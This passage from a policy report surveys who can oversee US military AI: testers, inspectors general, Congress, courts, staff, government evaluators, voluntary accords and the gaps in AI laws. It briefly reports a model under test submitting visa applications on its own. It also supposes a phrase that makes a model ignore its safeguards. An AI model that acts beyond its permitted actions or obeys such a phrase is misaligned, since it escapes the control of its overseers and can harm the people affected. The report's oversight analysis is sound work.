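The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) is more recent, but it surveyed national security practitioners, not researchers. A useful new survey would repeat the three-developer question with a random sample of researchers at leading conferences. It should also have separate questions about accidents and misuse, because the same person might trust the military to prevent one but not the other.

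### One government project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This would go much further than what the Pentagon does now, which is to buy models from several competing companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might set up such a project without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act allows the government to compel companies to supply it, and also to direct where essential supplies go. If the project took most of the advanced chips, other companies could not train competing models. Lawyers dispute whether the law would allow this without approval from Congress or the courts.

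Supporters argue that a single project would reduce the number of competitors. The race model gives this some support, but foreign rivals would remain and might become more hostile. If each team knows only its own capability and the merger raises hostility from 0.5 to 1, reducing five teams to two would still cut the risk from 44% to 33%, but reducing three to two would raise it from 25% to 33%. The model treats a merged team as no stronger than the others. A real one might gain a longer lead by pooling its talent and chips, and could use that lead to work on safety.

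A government project would also put elected officials in charge instead of company executives. That is an advantage in a democracy, but the same government would then develop the AI, use it and judge whether it was safe. Starr thought military organisations tend to give too much weight to the survival of the state and too little to harm to individuals. Secrecy would also make it hard for voters to judge decisions made on their behalf.

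Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea but proposes ways to make it safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to block the training of new models. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. They could also trigger an emergency pause, and anyone with concerns could raise them anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

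These measures would restore some of the independent review that secrecy removes. They would face the most pressure when intelligence agencies reported that a rival was close behind. In the race model, a leader cuts precautions at that moment, and a president who had set up the project to win would have a strong reason to overrule the board or replace its members. Allowing only Congress to remove the board would make this harder.

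Several experts in the 2009 survey also objected to a crash programme on practical grounds. They preferred to spread modest funding across different approaches, and recalled large efforts that had followed one idea and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. A central project could avoid this by supporting several research teams, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for its safety work, but the teams' managers might still favour the same approach.

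An agreement between countries would address foreign competition more directly. Shulman and Armstrong think states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that cheating would be harder to detect because AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A state that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a narrower agreement, under which leading states and companies would adopt standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. This would be difficult at present because the Pentagon's main suppliers sell it versions of the same models they sell to everyone else.

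## Finding out who can oversee the work

Several bodies can already examine military AI, but none sees all of it. A weapons tester may have access to secret results but little freedom to publish them, and a court can order disclosure only after someone sues.

| Overseer | What it may see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's operational test office | Records and test data on major weapons programmes, including secret ones | A major programme can't enter full production until the office has reported on it |
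| The Pentagon's inspector general | Nearly all the department's records | Documents and testimony, but the defence secretary can halt an inquiry on national security grounds |
| Congressional committees | Classified reports and briefings | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena; conditions on spending |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Agencies' records and many contractors' records | It can sue an agency for records but can't enforce its recommendations |
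| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case, including secret evidence | Disclosure, and an end to unlawful conduct |
| US and UK government AI evaluators | What companies and agencies agree to show them | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | What a company agrees to show them | Nothing |
| Staff | What they come across at work | Nothing, but the law protects some disclosures |

### Weapons testers and the inspector general

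Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether it worked. The office oversees tests of 268 systems, some of which use a lot of AI. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, halved its staff and ended all its contractor support, as Toh and Ayoub report.

In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the cuts by citing "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that an internal review had found. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and deliver weapons faster. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts left fewer people to check whether the services and their suppliers had tested properly.

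The Army's augmented-reality headset shows how expensive poor testing can be. The inspector general found in 2022 that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. The next year a congressman disclosed that most soldiers who used it had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, five times what the Pentagon expected to save each year from the cuts. The test office was fully staffed throughout, so staffing alone doesn't prevent such failures. Still, officials learned of the impairments by having soldiers try the headset, the kind of test the office exists to supervise.

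The test office may also have little to do with the leading AI companies. It concentrates on major weapons programmes, so a chatbot on an office portal or a small prototype agreement would normally fall outside its work. Other parts of the Pentagon test these products and have sometimes relied on the suppliers. Scale AI sells the Pentagon services based on language models, and the Pentagon had it develop a framework for testing such models. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, once asked suppliers to complete worksheets on responsible AI. A 2022 review by the unit found that some suppliers had left out basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Pentagon was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". The unit removed its responsible AI guidelines from its website in 2025.

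Even the customer may be unable to see inside a system. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. According to the memo, the Army could not control what users did or saw. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate any of these arrangements and has the legal power to obtain the documents. But inspectors general keep their jobs only as long as the president tolerates them. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

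### What Congress asked, and what it learned

Congressional committees have the strongest formal powers, but a committee rarely issues a subpoena unless its majority wants one. A single member can do little more than ask for information, as Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in a Senate with a Republican majority, has done twice.

Warren first wrote to Hegseth on 23 March 2026, after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. She argued that the Pentagon had to put meaningful constraints on AI and that a standard of "all lawful use" would leave room for serious abuses. In July she said the letter had produced no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard.

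In her second letter, dated 6 July, she asked ten questions and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. He could have done so privately, so the result should be recorded as "unspecified". Some of the information has come out in other ways, though.

| What Warren asked in July | What is public from other sources |
|---|---|
| The full terms for all eight companies on classified networks, and any differences between them | Selected clauses that OpenAI released, and redacted papers from The Intercept's lawsuit |
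| Whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May | OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance in March; the full text is not public |
| Whether AI helps to select targets, and how officials check its accuracy | The Army has used Maven to help choose targets; current error rates are not public |
| Whether the Pentagon uses AI on bulk data about Americans | The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data; whether it applies AI to the data is unspecified |
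| How the Pentagon compares different companies' models | Anthropic's court case disclosed the procedure for testing Claude, but no results |

Lawsuits have therefore revealed more than the senator's letters. But the letters show only what one member of the minority can learn without the full powers of Congress. The Pentagon would find the same ten questions much harder to ignore if the chair of an armed services committee sent them with a subpoena.

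Congress can also require information by law, usually through the annual defence authorisation act. Since 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell the defence committees when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, including which system the waiver covers, why it was granted and how long it lasts. Before that, Congress knew little about how the directive worked in practice. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the senior review the directive requires for some systems, but in 2023 it declined to say whether this was still true.

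The act for fiscal year 2025 added a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for 2026, the latest to become law, required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models across the department. It also required a steering committee to study more advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The committee's job is to advise on policy, so a coder shouldn't count it as a military AGI programme, but its report could show whether the department is planning one.

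Legislators may struggle to judge these reports. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Toh and Ayoub argue that it now relies too much on experts from the industry. The GAO can fill part of the gap. It reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. It can also examine company records under many "other transaction" agreements, since those worth more than $5 million must normally allow this. However, the law exempts a company that has had no other agreement with audit rights in the previous year, and a senior official can waive the requirement. These exceptions help newcomers to military work, whose records are often the hardest to find elsewhere.

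### What reaches a court, and what staff can report

Courts can force the government to explain itself, but they almost never examine the conduct of war or secret surveillance, as Toh and Ayoub point out. Someone injured in an air strike would seldom know that AI had helped to choose the target. If they did sue, the government could argue that a trial would expose state secrets.

A supplier that loses its contract is in a much better position to sue, because it knows what happened and can show a financial loss. That is why Anthropic's litigation produced so much evidence about how the Pentagon used Claude. Companies that accept the Pentagon's terms have no reason to sue, so the public knows least about the suppliers still doing the work.

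Employees may know things that outsiders can't find out. Federal law protects defence contractors' staff from retaliation if they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a breach of law connected with the contract or a serious danger to public safety. They can report to the inspector general, a member of Congress, the GAO or certain other officials. The law was written for contracts and grants, so it is less certain to protect staff working under "other transaction" agreements. It doesn't protect staff who give secrets to a journalist, and they may show classified material only to people authorised to receive it.

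An engineer who thinks a lawful use of a model is wrong has even less protection, because there may be no wrongdoing to report. Google staff in this position protested openly against Project Maven in 2018, and much of what the public first learned about Google's role came from that dispute.

### The government's AI evaluators

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests advanced models, but neither body can legally require developers to submit them. The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

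In spring 2026 the centre seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new testing agreements with companies, and the centre had published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the White House had already removed one director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a web page about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

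Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the centre was still expected to test models and share its results within government. An unsigned news tracker, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), links the change to an executive order of 2 June and describes a move towards classified evaluation by national security agencies. If so, testing may continue or even improve while the public learns less about it. Secrecy is easier to defend for a result that explains how to use a model to attack a power grid than for a finding that a model often gives wrong answers.

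Support for the centre's work crosses party lines. In June, the Republican senator Budd argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more of its research would help American developers, and he copied the letter to the director of the National Security Agency. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily, and the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

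ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, adds that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). Their fear about future findings isn't evidence that anyone has altered one, but outsiders would have no way to tell without published assessments.

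Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It publishes research and works with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of advanced AI. But companies choose what to give it, and it has no right to inspect model versions on the Pentagon's networks.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. They can publish more freely than a government body, although a company may withhold details. They would need security clearances and permission from both the company and the customer to test a military version. No outside evaluator appears to have published such a test.

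### Safety measures agreed in private

In January 2024, the American government was about to start making AI companies report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). President Biden had ordered the reporting. Trump rescinded the order a year later, and his administration has since relied on voluntary arrangements.

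In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that legislators had criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy and that large technology companies were suggesting ideas in order to keep their federal contracts. A company that wants to keep those contracts has a good reason to follow the framework, even without a legal duty, but it also has a reason to argue for measures it can easily meet. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that many details were confidential, so outsiders can't judge which reason had more influence.

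The chief executives of several AI companies signed a separate accord with Trump in September. The next month he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to decide how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

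The task force's first action followed an incident at Anthropic. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a vice chair of the task force and is building the system companies will use to warn the government of security breaches, attempts to bypass safeguards and similar problems. He helps oversee the companies whose models he buys. He will probably learn about faults sooner than an office with no military connection would. But a supplier might hesitate to report a fault to an important customer, and Michael would have to judge reports from Anthropic, whose exclusion from military work he recommended.

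In early December, six companies accepted deadlines under the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
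| January 2027 | Bring in basic company standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet that commitment even if the auditor took two years to report. The six companies also don't include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle or Reflection, which are four of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks. Anthropic has accepted the deadlines but can't sell to the Pentagon.

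To find out whether the audits cover military work, a reader can ask which versions of a model the auditor may test, whether the auditor's staff have security clearances, and who receives the report. An audit that covers only the public version would provide no direct evidence about the version on a classified network.

### Where AI laws stop

Most AI laws exempt some or all military work. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a company operates them. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and hospitals, and it applies to a military system once the police start using it.

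The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the most advanced models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government". The law protects staff who warn of catastrophic risks, but because of that exclusion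 it probably wouldn't protect someone who objected to a lawful military use. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and developers may black out parts of their reports to protect national security.

New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so its limits are probably similar. Anyone relying on it should read the amended text rather than the bill the legislature passed in 2025.

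A 2024 US presidential memorandum sets rules for AI in national security. Agencies must keep a list of high-impact uses and test those systems, but they don't have to show the list to Congress. An agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Each waiver lasts a year and can be renewed indefinitely. The memorandum leaves autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive. Toh and Ayoub report that the Trump administration was still considering changes to the memorandum in March 2026.

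### One model sold to the public and to a military

Suppose a large Californian developer releases a model to the public in America and Europe, then retrains a copy on military documents and supplies that copy to the Pentagon on a classified network.

| Duty | Public version | Military version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies: technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports | Doesn't apply if the use is exclusively military |
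| California: report on release | Applies | May apply if the retraining changed the model substantially, but the company can black out secrets, and a conflicting federal contract takes priority |
| California: incident reports | Apply | May apply, but not to risks from lawful federal activity |
| The 2024 memorandum | Doesn't apply to ordinary customers | Applies to the Pentagon, which can waive its safeguards |
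| The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Doesn't apply | Applies if the model becomes part of such a weapon |
| The company's usage policy | Applies to customers | Only as far as the contract adopts it |

The company has most of the duties for the public version, but the Pentagon has most of those for the military version and also decides whether it has met its own duties. A full safety report for the public version does not therefore mean that anyone has published, or even written, a similar one for the military version.

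A fault that both versions share is difficult to handle. Suppose the company's cleared engineers discover on the classified network that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its safeguards. The phrase works on the public version too. The company still has its ordinary duties for the public model, but the engineers can't tell uncleared colleagues what they saw. The contract should state in advance how the company can get permission to repeat the test on the public model. If the engineers found the fault there, the company could repair and report it without mentioning the military.

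A fault found in the public version should be easier to pass on, because the information isn't secret. The company would still have to find out whether the Pentagon had installed the fix. The record of Claude Gov showed that a developer may be unable to change its own model once the military is running it.

### What each remedy would reveal and cost

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main cost | What it would leave hidden |
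|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing fuller award data | Who pays whom, how much, and whose model is inside a product | Small, since officials already hold most of the data | How the military uses a model and how well it works |
| Evaluators with clearances | Errors and refusals in the version actually in use | Specialist staff, clearances and some delay | The results, unless someone publishes a summary |
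| Reports to Congress | Approved uses, waivers and serious incidents | Officials' time and a risk of leaks | Anything in a classified section |
| Disclosure by companies | Limits on use, special versions and the company's own tests | Legal and commercial risk for the company | What the customer does without the company's knowledge |
| International declarations | Which practices governments publicly accept | Diplomatic effort | Whether anyone keeps the promises |

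Publishing fuller award data would be the easiest improvement. The government could add "other transaction" agreements to USAspending and require contractors to name the AI models in their products. That would save outsiders much of the searching these deals now require. Secret contracts would still be missing, and a complete list of payments wouldn't show whether the models were safe.

Only evaluators with access to the military version could produce direct evidence about its behaviour. The Pentagon's test office already has cleared staff, legal access to data and a duty to report to Congress, so restoring and extending it would be quicker than creating a new office. Restoring the staff would cost at most about the $300 million a year that the Pentagon expected to save by cutting them. Hiring specialists in language models would add to that cost.

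Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software recognised a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. The software has no doubt changed since, but a legislator can learn more from a few figures like these than from a long description of the testing process. An enemy could also use them, for example by moving tanks when it snows. A reasonable compromise would be to give Congress the figures at once and publish them when the Pentagon replaces that version of the software.

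Reports to Congress cost less than testing but depend on what officials choose to record. A bill by Senator Peter Welch would require the Pentagon to submit yearly risk assessments of its AI. Toh and Ayoub consider the bill a starting point and also want the GAO to check whether the department follows its own rules. That check would make the reports much more valuable, because the GAO could compare a sample of them with the underlying records.

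Voluntary disclosure by companies works badly because a supplier that publishes its limits may lose work to a competitor that doesn't. If Congress required the same disclosures from every supplier, none would be at a disadvantage. The requirement could start with a public list of the special versions each company supplies and the tests it has run on them, leaving out secret details.

International declarations are the easiest commitments for governments to make, but also the hardest to check. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it, but it isn't legally binding. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and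 independent checks. The compact would add little to the oversight of military AI if governments excluded defence from it, as the Council of Europe did from its AI treaty.

Allies could learn more by testing systems together. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (Henry and Shattuck) reports a recommendation from a 2025 conference that alliances such as NATO set up permanent joint programmes to test military AI and try to make it fail. Participants also wanted mandatory records of what AI systems do, even in low-risk work such as logistics. With those records, investigators could check whether a system had played any part in a mistaken strike. Anthropic's chief executive could not say whether Claude had played any part in the strike on the school in Minab.
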